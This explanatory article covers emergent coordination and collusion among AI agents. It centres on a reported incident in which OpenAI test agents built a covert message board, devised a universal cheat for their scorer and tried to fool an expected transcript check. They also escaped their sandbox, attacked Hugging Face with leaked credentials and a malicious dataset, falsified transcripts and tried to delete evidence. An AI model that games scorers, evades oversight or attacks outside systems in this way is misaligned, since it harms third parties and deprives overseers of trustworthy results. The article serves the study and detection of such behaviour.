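# Emergent coordination among AI agents in cyber attack and defence

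## What is emergent coordination among AI agents?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how they would be graded. Nobody had told the agents to work together, and OpenAI had given them no channel for doing so.

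Emergent coordination occurs when agents adjust their actions to one another without being designed or instructed to. This definition is hard to apply because agents often look coordinated when they aren't, and because much real coordination is designed. Most of the evidence comes from two accounts of the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The other is OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

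### Agents, sandboxes and scorers

A language model on its own takes one input and returns one output. An agent is a running copy of such a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, keeps a state from one turn to the next, makes and carries out plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, so thousands of agents may share one model, each with its own task and its own record of what it has done.

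Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. At OpenAI, each run had a separate sandbox with a command line and restricted network access. The sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages, from which agents could fetch the programs they needed. The agents left their messages in this store. Separate sandboxes isolate two agents only if neither can write anything the other can read.

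The scorer is the program that determines whether an agent has passed its task. In ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI was running in July, each task names a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string. Scorers are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a scorer rates the attempts, and the training procedure makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the procedure responds only to the score, it can also strengthen reward hacking, which means obtaining a passing score by means the task setter did not intend. OpenAI reports that in its own training runs, an agent had to rebuild a software library that it could query but not inspect. The agent found a way to the hidden original and copied it into its answer, and the reward it received reinforced this behaviour.

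An agent can reward hack alone, but reward hacking matters for coordination because it can give agents with quite different tasks a common interest. A trick that fools the scorer on one task may well work on all the others.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions into a computer network go through the same few stages. Attackers start with reconnaissance, finding out what machines there are, what software they run and where someone has been careless. They then gain first access through a software flaw or a leaked password. Next, they try lateral movement, spreading from one compromised machine to others on the network and usually gaining wider permissions along the way. The last stage is taking data.

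The Hugging Face incident includes examples of each. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents that were scanning the company's research network for services that would respond. In July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Agents later ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live systems, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

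This sequence describes a lone attacker better than a group. Ten agents can be working on four different stages at once, and an agent that finds a password can share it so the others don't have to search for one. OpenAI therefore advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated operations proceed linearly.

### Four cases that look alike from outside

Suppose an operator sends ten agents into a network of 100 machines, one of which holds an unprotected password file. Each agent has time to search ten machines. Someone watching the network sees 100 searches, which could be explained in at least four ways.

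**Copies acting alike.** Ten copies of one model, given the same instructions, tend to make the same choices. All ten start with the machines whose names look most promising, so they search roughly the same ten machines and reach the same server within minutes of one another. This looks like a coordinated attack to someone monitoring the network, even though the agents haven't communicated.

This may have happened in the Hugging Face incident, where investigators estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model. Two of them set up personal mailboxes on the message board about five hours apart. The investigators believe that the later agent didn't know about the earlier mailbox, which no other agent ever used. The first clear case of copying they found came roughly eight hours after the second mailbox, when an agent looked into another's inbox and then made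 its own on the same pattern.

In **designed coordination**, a person sets up roles, channels or a lead agent in advance. For example, an operator with ten agents can assign each one ten different machines, so that the search covers all 100, and have one agent collect the reports. This is an ordinary way to use agents. OpenAI trains its frontier models to launch a few subagents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool.

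**Emergent coordination** can arise among agents whose instructions mention no other agents. For example, one agent finds a shared folder and leaves a list of the machines it has searched. Another finds the list, skips those machines and adds the ones it searches itself. As the notes accumulate, the searches overlap less. Such a group may well acquire a leader. On the Hugging Face message board, a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active, though no person had appointed it.

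**Collusion** is coordination against the interest of whoever runs the agents. For example, an operator might want ten independent searches to estimate how hard the password file is to find. If one agent finds the file and posts its location, and the other nine report it as their own discovery, the operator will believe the file is easy to find, even though only one agent found it independently.

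The traffic in the shared folder might be the same in the last two cases. "Emergent" and "designed" refer to where the coordination came from, while "collusion" refers to whom it harms. One episode can therefore be both emergent and collusive, as the Hugging Face incident was. Collusion can also be designed. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) instructed models to collude to get known cases for training a detector.

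Papers differ somewhat on what else collusion requires. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list it with miscoordination and conflict as a way groups of agents can fail, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes it only as cooperation in an undesired manner. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) both add that the cooperation must be secret. *Colosseum* (2026) requires only that a coalition steer a cooperative system away from its designer's objective. Secrecy seems a poor requirement. The agents on the message board wrote mostly in readable English, and a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using an earlier board in May, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the July attack was not collusion.

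Another possible requirement is that the colluders benefit. Rose and colleagues discuss a definition by Foxabbott and others, under which agents collude if they jointly benefit while harming a victim. They object that applying it requires knowing what counts as a benefit to each agent, and it is not even clear that language models have coherent preferences. In the Hugging Face incident, no agent ended up worse off and none was obviously better off, while an outside company was harmed. Rose and colleagues instead let the operator decide which actions count as harmful. But operators do not always know what they want. OpenAI concedes that finding shortcuts is often desirable in an agent, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training.

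In popular usage, "swarm" covers most of these cases. CBS News (2026), in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, applies the word both to hospital agents instructed to divide up administrative work and to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It also quotes the AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger, who compares a swarm to a bee colony that could be viewed as a single mind. This comparison fits copies acting alike better than it fits the message board, where agents overwrote one another's files, complained about it, and in one case accidentally impersonated another agent. The article's figure of 1,200 attackers is too high, because that is the number of agents that used the board.

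### Telling the cases apart

Three tests help. One can cut the channel between the agents and see whether their behaviour changes, check whether their actions complement one another, and look for references to one another's plans. In the ten-agent search the results would be roughly these:

| | Channel cut | Complementary actions | References to others' plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies acting alike | No change | No, they duplicate | None |
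| Designed coordination | Division of work suffers | Yes, from the start | Yes, in the official channel |
| Emergent coordination | Agents fall back into overlap | Increasingly | Usually, in an improvised channel |
| Collusion | The harmful action stops | Sometimes; nine agents may copy one answer | Sometimes, unless the agents hide them |

Cutting the channel is the most informative of the three. Rose and colleagues include it in their strict definition of collusion, which requires that the members of a group communicate, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing each other's actions, and then take the harmful action. For each member, there must also be some message whose removal would have prevented the action. Checking this last condition requires rerunning the episode without the message, which is feasible in a laboratory but often impossible after a real incident. The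 investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the research model behind most of it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

Rose and colleagues therefore fall back on a weaker criterion, that harmful actions accompanied communication between the agents. They also mention an intermediate option, checking whether earlier messages help to predict later actions.

Agents can act at the same time without coordinating. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board fell silent at once. Wijk and colleagues think it more likely that an external process shut them down than that they withdrew together. Where no rerun is possible, better evidence comes from information that an agent could only have got from another agent, such as a password that only the other had found. The incident offers evidence of this sort, because agents in separate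 tests reused a credential that others had extracted from Hugging Face and posted to the board.

The channel is also not always obvious. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten agents a guessing game in which their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Some groups still settled into stable, complementary roles through this shared feedback alone. In the network search, deleting the shared folder might likewise leave the agents able to see which files others had opened or moved, so a fair test has to remove those traces too.

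Complementary actions are evidence of coordination only if they exceed what independent agents would produce by chance. Ten identical searchers cover 10 of the 100 machines, and ten with a perfect division of labour cover all 100. But ten agents who each independently pick ten machines at random will cover 100 × (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) on average, or about 65. A watcher who saw 65 machines searched might infer a division of labour where there was none. Coverage well above that figure would suggest coordination, and so would coverage that climbed after the first note appeared. Chance agreement is less of a worry in Riedl's game because identical strategies fail in it. If all ten agents raise their guesses after "too low", the total overshoots, and then all ten lower them again.

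Evidence of coordination is easiest to interpret when agents refer to plans. In one exchange on the message board, an agent that wanted to replace another agent's file announced a countdown and went ahead when no one vetoed it. The owner returned, thanked it and held off on its own changes. This exchange is hard to explain by the agents' similarity alone.

Still, agents can appear more coordinated than they are. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier step, then took the silence as consent. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and they warn that the resulting summaries may exaggerate how coordinated the group was. Coordination can also be underestimated, because agents may not mention it. In one setting where models colluded without instruction, Rose and colleagues report that the models put the coordination into words in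 the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

None of these tests can distinguish designed from emergent coordination, because both depend on a channel and both may show a division of labour. Telling the two apart requires reading the agents' instructions and, as far as possible, finding out how the developer trained them.

### Why "emergent" is a matter of degree

The training history complicates the claim that nobody designed what happened in July. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through the official tool. When it reviewed the reasoning that models had written during training, it found rare cases in which agents used improvised channels while the tool was switched off. Typically, one agent had left notes in a shared system, either to aid its own memory or to test the system, and another agent found them and inferred that it was not alone. Training then reinforced the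 habit. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The research model had also trained while an earlier message board was in use.

The cases range from ten agents whose model never encountered another agent in training to agents whose operator assigns their roles. Between these are agents whose model learned to collaborate using a tool that is now absent, followed by agents whose model was rewarded for improvising a substitute. Closer to assigned roles are agents whose operator tells them that other agents are present. Riedl found that giving each agent a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do was enough to produce goal-directed, complementary roles that no one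 had assigned.

The Hugging Face agents belong somewhere in the middle. Their general readiness to collaborate came at least partly from training, but nobody instructed them to use this channel, pursue the projects they chose on it or adopt the rules they made for themselves. It is uncertain how much the training contributed. OpenAI says only that it believes the behaviour generalised from the official tool, and that the reinforcement likely made the idea of a message board more evident to the agents. A researcher suggested to the investigators that training to collaborate might explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers, but the question was outside the investigators' remit. Training the same model without the collaboration tool and repeating the test would check the effect directly, but OpenAI halted all training and use of that model on July 25.

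## How did separate OpenAI agents come to attack Hugging Face together?

The conditions of the July test help explain why the agents attacked an outside company, which a general readiness to collaborate doesn't explain by itself. Many of the agents could not complete their tasks, and they had days to keep trying. They could see one another's traces in a shared store, and they were wrong about how OpenAI would grade them. Some of these conditions had been in place since the spring, and agents had responded to them in much the same way before.

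### Impossible tasks and long runs

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program (the target) to obtain a secret string (the flag). The target runs outside the agent's sandbox. The agents were instructed to use only the named flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the named flaw. These programs are included because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a bug is useful to an attacker. The agent that later founded the main message board was given one of them, with a flaw that affected only some output that the rest of the program discarded.

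OpenAI gives a lower figure of 22 per cent, based on the 198 tasks that no model has answered correctly in many attempts. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if even 30 per cent of the tasks were impossible, at least 269 should have gone unsolved. Perhaps the developers' estimate is too high, or models obtained some of the flags without using the named flaw.

OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. If this counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, including no more than 15 of the 700 that some model had solved. Agents with a solvable task seem mostly to have worked on it without discussing it there.

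OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its public models and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do. Many agents ran for days, and those allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent.

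The agents gained nothing by giving up. An analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its account of what went wrong. This can only be part of the explanation, since the same marking applied to all the agents in the test and most never joined the board.

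The stuck agents came together through the internal package store, which ran on a product called Artifactory. ExploitGym's targets are existing software, so an agent that is getting nowhere is likely to think of fetching another version of the program or looking for published instructions. The package store was almost the only place to try. It also did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent exploring it could see what other agents had been fetching. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even an unusual idea would occur to many of them, and this one led them all to the package store.

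### The boards before July

Agents had been leaving files in the store for months. The first event on OpenAI's list is a file that agents wrote there on April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't open. It tried to make the store fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file there.

The first message came on May 12. An agent in another training run needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. Thinking another agent might have the file, it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents were finding such notes, and they later began to write their own. The agents were not hacking at this stage. The shared login OpenAI had given them to install packages also let them write files.

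By May 26, agents had found a way through the store to the open internet, relying partly on information from the board. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. Over the following week, they used it to run their own commands and passed the results to one another.

OpenAI had a good opportunity to stop this on June 27. The staff who looked into that day's network scan traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

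Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the store brought it down. Responders looking into the outage the next day found an administrator account that agents had created. They took the store offline and replaced it on July 6 with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages. They also withdrew the shared login and blocked the method agents had used to become administrators. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the messages, and the repairs addressed the break-in but left agents a way to communicate. An agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could still create folders in the new store, and other agents could read the folders' names.

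### A cheat that worked, and a check that did not exist

OpenAI approved a restart on July 7 and launched several large ExploitGym experiments. Within a few hours of the start of the first run, agents had reached an outside website. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, some were exchanging messages through an improvised channel. At about 23:00, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task unknowingly started a second channel. It had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that many other agents were using the same store, so it asked them for ideas by putting its question in a folder name.

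This second channel became the main message board. OpenAI dates the first entry on it to 16:01, seven hours before the first message in the investigators' account. OpenAI's entry was probably a test, since Wijk and colleagues report that the founding agent discovered it could create folders, made some test entries, and only thought of using them to communicate about seven hours later.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board and were close to a solution. Within the first hour, an agent had suggested that ExploitGym generates its flags by a predictable rule, so any agent could calculate the flag for its own task without attacking the target. Another agent later obtained a real flag and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. Wijk and colleagues say the agents took under four hours to develop this universal cheat.

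The agents could have submitted the calculated flag at this point, and each would have received a passing score. They held back because they believed that the scorer made two checks. It would compare the flag with the right answer, and then a second AI model would read the transcript, the record of everything the agent had done, to see whether the flag had come from the named flaw. They had learned of these checks from the paper describing ExploitGym, and the warning in their instructions was consistent with this. OpenAI had not implemented the second check.

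This belief made the calculated flag seem harmful. Agents expected the second model to check where the flag first appeared in the transcript, so an agent that had even seen its calculated flag thought it could no longer pass honestly. Agents called this being "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. An agent with an impossible task was therefore stuck even when it knew the answer, unless the group could fool a scorer that none of them had seen.

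If the agents had known how the scorer really worked, they would probably have submitted their calculated flags and finished. OpenAI would have had inflated test results, and Hugging Face might never have been involved. The agents responded to the threat of a transcript check by putting far more effort into getting round it, though a real check might have caught the cheating.

From the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began, most activity on the board was aimed at fooling the scorer. Some agents built easier versions of their target programs and tried to have them substituted for the originals. Others left small scripts to report what the scorer did after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Early on July 11, one of these scripts revealed the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

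### Why Hugging Face

At about 08:00 on July 9, the founding agent came across a Hugging Face dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Access required the owner's approval, so the agent asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. Records of earlier attempts might show how a scorer had treated them, and agents also hoped to find runs of ExploitGym itself.

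Some agents went further and speculated that Hugging Face's own servers might host the target programs or part of the scorer. The investigators could not determine whether there was good reason to think so. Agents assigned to look for a connection to the targets found none.

At about 09:40 on July 10, an agent searching for credentials found some that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and posted them to the board. Agents spent the rest of that day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets, but made little progress. A few requests succeeded, others went unanswered, and Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots.

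The break-in began shortly after 04:30 on July 11, when the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a dataset designed to make one of Hugging Face's servers return internal data while processing the file. The returned data included credentials for the company's live systems, which were on the message board by 05:04. Another agent used the same method and posted instructions. At that point about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, and the share quickly rose to over 90 per cent.

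At 16:07, an agent used a different flaw to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. From there, agents spread to other machines and collected credentials. By about midnight, one agent had administrator-level but read-only access to a cluster, and early on July 12 others showed that they could also make changes. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running the first commands on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

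### July 12 and 13

The sudden stop at about 01:30 on July 12 removed much of the group, including all eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Traffic on the message board fell sharply, and the investigators say the attack wound down from this point.

OpenAI's list of events gives a different impression. At 17:28 that day, agents brought a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file into OpenAI's environment. At 22:59 they connected a machine they controlled to Hugging Face's internal network, and at 00:50 on July 13 they were downloading the company's source code. The message count was evidently a poor measure of how much harm the group was doing, since a few agents with the right credentials could go further than hundreds had the day before.

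Hugging Face locked the agents out later on July 13. It also contacted the cloud company Modal to close off a customer's sandbox that the agents had hacked and were using as a base. Other agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's package store the same day, and the lockout did not end the activity inside OpenAI.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 19, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*,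 a page it has since updated, OpenAI calls the incident the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models. It also says it first saw the episode mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

### How many agents took part

The headline numbers describe different groups, and it is easy to mix them up.

| Figure | Counted out of | What to bear in mind |
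|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents on the board | Tens of thousands launched | The exact number launched is not public |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | About 1.2 million entries | Most entries are fragments of files |
| About 700 attackers | The 1,200 on the board | Includes agents that only looked for credentials |
| Over 90 per cent joining the attack | 533 agents | Counts only those on the board for at least four hours before the attack began |
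| About 95 per cent from one research model | Agents in the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, accounts for the rest |

The figure of over 90 per cent is the share of agents that went along after reaching the board, and it does not mean that nine in ten OpenAI agents will attack a company if invited. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of the agents reached the board. Most of those had been given an impossible task and had already started looking for a way to cheat. The investigators studied only agents whose transcripts referred to the board, so their findings don't show how many others saw it and kept away.

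The attack also kept drawing in newcomers. Ninety per cent of 533 is 480, so about 170 to 220 of the 700 attackers had not been on the board before the attack. According to the investigators, agents that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly.

GPT-5.6 Sol may have been more reluctant to attack than the research model, but the evidence is shaky. One search for transcripts referring to the main board produced 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol, so Sol accounted for about 10 per cent of these transcripts but only about 5 per cent of the attackers. Taken literally, these figures mean that roughly 35 of the 122 Sol agents attacked, compared with about 665 of the 1,074 research-model agents. However, the 5 per cent is a rough estimate, and the two models may have differed in their tasks, their budgets or when they were running.

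### How far to trust the three accounts

The investigators had the best view of the agents' thinking because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, along with the contents of the main board. To check how complete the transcripts were, they looked for the agent behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and traced six more to an agent or its script, so the transcripts are unlikely to be missing a large group of participants.

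The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They later redid most of their analysis on a larger set, but some of the anecdotes and smaller counts still come from the earlier one. The transcripts didn't record times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when most things happened.

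The investigators' dependence on AI analysis is a bigger problem. Transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the model that summarised them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The investigators report that the model missed a large amount of data while preparing one early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Counts of simple events, such as messages sent, should be more reliable than judgements about why an agent did something.

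The transcripts are not entirely reliable. The investigators found at least 96 in which agents had falsified small passages as experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could look at and publish. It set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts begin on July 7 or later. The safeguards, the training that produced the behaviour and OpenAI's handling of the incident were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions was left out. One gap they note concerns how the research model was trained and used, which bears directly on how far the coordination was emergent.

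The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI did not have to make this much detail public. OpenAI deserves credit for doing so, but because the disclosure was voluntary, the company could set the terms.

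OpenAI's own report covers a longer period, from April to late July, and draws on system logs that the investigators could not query themselves, so it is the better source for what happened on which machine and when. It is also a company's account of its own failure, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. The investigators did not see the report before publication or check its claims. The two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI used some of the investigators' findings, and the investigators used OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for technical details of the attack.

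The investigators and OpenAI disagree in a few places. The investigators say that the agent searching on July 10 quickly found two working credentials, while OpenAI says it found 14. OpenAI's number is more likely to be right because it has access to the logs. More importantly, they disagree about what the agents wanted. OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but the investigators think that learning how the scorer worked mattered more. The Decoder, a news site, gave the same aim as OpenAI when it reported on Hugging Face's forensic analysis, which counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

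To examine this, they had AI agents classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The main motive was understanding the scorer for around 60 per cent, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. These labels were not checked closely, and the categories overlap, since one record of an old attempt might supply both a solution and clues about grading. A simpler argument seems more persuasive. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and had a way to calculate their flags, so they had little use for a stolen answer unless they could also make it look legitimate.

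The third account, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on September 25, is an outside reconstruction from public data. Three of its authors work at a startup whose product OpenAI agents had tried to use in June. While investigating those attempts, they discovered that agents had stored pieces of their scripts on a public link-shortening service during the July attack, creating almost a million links. The authors reassembled over 80,000 pieces of code and data, and Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched what it had found in its own investigation.

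This is valuable because OpenAI did not select the evidence. It supports the technical parts of the account, including the agents' use of public web services to get around their limited internet access. It also adds details, such as the agents' attempts to query other companies' language models through Hugging Face and to delete evidence of what they had done. The attempts to delete evidence fit poorly with the investigators' finding that agents rarely seemed concerned about hiding from humans, although the investigators warned that their searches could have missed stronger examples.

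A recovered script shows what an agent prepared, but not necessarily whether it worked, and it reveals much less about motives than a transcript does. It is also hard to tell from the links how many agents were involved, so the figure of 700 in the opening line presumably comes from the investigators. Swarm traces claims that none of its details had been disclosed before, but OpenAI's August report had already described agents relaying requests through a screenshot service and obtaining credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform.

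## How did the agents divide the work and settle conflicts?

The agents' message board was a list of folder names in OpenAI's package store, and any agent could add to it under any name. No agent could make another obey, but over four days they found ways to hand over projects, reserve shared files and block one another's plans. OpenAI describes the result as a structured protocol for sorting and directing messages, sharing tools and files, and resolving conflicting actions. Most of the detail comes from Wijk and colleagues.

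### Messages, files and mailboxes

Every message had to fit in a folder name. Agents began each one with "zz" because the usual tool for reading the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top. The founding agent may have taken the prefix from a repository called "zzhacked" that it saw when it first looked around. After the prefix, agents wrote a word for the kind of message, such as ASK, ANSWER, OFFER or URGENT, and usually the sender's name, the time and a tag to put on any reply.

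Many agents named themselves after their tasks, which made it easier to spot others with the same task. Some agents that shared a task formed teams to solve it or cheat on it.

The agents' messages were extremely terse. The founding agent's first message named its task and the flaw, described the obstacle in two words and asked for ideas. Other agents often understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks and already had most of the context.

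Agents had to upload anything longer in pieces. Between July 7 and 13 the investigators identified 5,161 files spread over 972,978 entries, or nearly 190 entries per file. Many agents wrote scripts to send and reassemble the pieces, but the investigators could not reconstruct 1,366 of the 5,855 files in the whole collection, or 23 per cent, because pieces were missing or corrupted.

By the evening of July 9 the board was so full that listing its top level meant reading 14 megabytes of text. At 21:13 an agent made a folder for its own mail and asked another agent to leave a result there, but no message ever arrived. About five hours later a second agent ran into the same clutter, independently made an inbox and posted instructions for using it. Within minutes it tried to send a reply to another agent's inbox, but that agent didn't have one.

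The colleague, which seems to have been working on the same task, first wrote to the new inbox about five hours later and eventually made its own. The practice then spread to more agents. An agent new to the practice inspected another agent's inbox seven minutes after it was created, reasoned that its own replies would be easier to find in a smaller folder, and copied the pattern. Its inbox eventually collected 124 entries. The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of July 13.

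The second mailbox may have succeeded because its owner and a partner had ongoing work to discuss. The first agent had asked only one agent for one result, so if that agent didn't respond, the others had little reason to try the folder.

### The successor and its assignments

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founding agent and much more computing to use before its run ended. It asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, so it posted a compressed file of findings and current projects. The newcomer learned from the file that another agent had already inspected one piece of source code, so it skipped that step. The founder kept working with the computing it had left, and later tested other agents' results.

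The successor soon complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and decided to delegate. That morning it gave two other agents parts of a project to break out of the sandbox and kept a part for itself, telling each agent what to take and what to leave alone. It also asked two agents to audit its early findings. By about 13:00 it had sent 31 assignments, nine of them for the sandbox project, and it went on to send hundreds.

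This agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share fell from roughly 20 per cent on July 9 to about 5 per cent by July 11, as other coordinators became more active. These figures are uncertain because they compare counts based on two different definitions of an assignment.

The successor also influenced agents indirectly, because agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 17 to 48 per cent.

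The successor's main contribution may have been keeping projects going after others lost interest. On July 9, one agent had proposed the scripts for reporting on the scorer. Several agents with little budget left tried them, and a few of the scripts showed that some process had read the flag, but the effort petered out. The successor later read the reports, decided the question mattered and appointed a series of owners to pursue it.

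It told these owners to recruit volunteers near the end of their budgets. Such agents had the least time to lose if an experiment went wrong, while the long-running owners could keep track of the results. None of the recruits on July 10 seems to have got a report back from the scorer. Early on July 11 the owners found a more promising candidate, the agent whose script revealed the start of the scorer's command. A dozen or more agents offered it files or suggestions.

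Putting one agent in charge of a problem did not guarantee progress. The successor also assigned an agent to find out how to make the target programs reload, and that agent tried many approaches with little success.

### Coordinators and lanes in the attack

The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. After an agent confirmed that the malicious dataset worked, another agent dropped its earlier project, posted an alert and set up a separate area of the board for the attack. The first agent to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server became one of the main coordinators, along with an agent called LILY. They assigned others to "lanes", the agents' word for specialised parts of the operation. The successor also sent some assignments but was not a main coordinator.

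Leadership therefore seems to have depended partly on which agent had made the latest useful discovery. An agent that had just found a way into a system had more information than the others about what to try next, so they had good reason to consult it.

Many agents found their own roles. Only 25 of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour had a direct assignment or division of labour among their motives, according to the investigators' rough AI labels. But that hour came about eight hours before the first commands ran on a Hugging Face server, so assignments may have mattered more later, after the work was divided into lanes.

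A few agents bargained. One offered to monitor another's replacement program and restore it if it disappeared, in return for the same service. The other agreed and reported that its guard was running. Such explicit trades were a very small part of the traffic, and most agents helped without asking for anything back.

### Holds, vetoes and silence

Agents used a few words to avoid getting in one another's way. An agent used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or to announce that it would do so itself. It used VETO to block a step that another agent had proposed, and STOP to call off work. The owner of a file was the agent that others expected to make any changes to it.

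These rules worked well when one agent replaced another's file after a countdown. The file was a team's easier version of a target program, kept in the package store. Agent B owned it, and the team had agreed that only one agent would write to it. Then the file disappeared and B didn't respond.

Another member, D, tested its own copy of the file and considered whether breaking the single-writer rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. D followed the example of a third agent, which had once faced a similar problem and waited before making an emergency upload. D announced a countdown and uploaded its copy when no one vetoed it.

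The agent that allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier step had less justification than D. Silence is good evidence of consent only if the others have had a chance to read the proposal, and an agent running a long command could easily miss a message for 40 seconds. The length of D's countdown is not public, so D may not have waited much longer. But D had tested its file, was following a precedent and was restoring something the team already wanted there, while the other agent had little besides the silence to justify its step.

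An explicit veto could stop an action. One agent found email credentials on a hijacked machine outside OpenAI and considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. Judging by its name, the agent that objected was the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and designed the malicious dataset, so it was evidently willing to break into a company's servers but not to email a researcher under false pretences.

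Holds were easier to ignore. One agent saw that many others were violating a hold and had probably overloaded a queue, but it decided to keep to the hold itself. Another found that someone had overwritten its code repository despite its hold, so the job it had planned would run the wrong program. It suspected the culprit was "reckless or malign" and decided to restore the code and post a veto. The package store did not enforce holds, so a hold protected a file only if every agent that could change the file had read the message and chose to comply.

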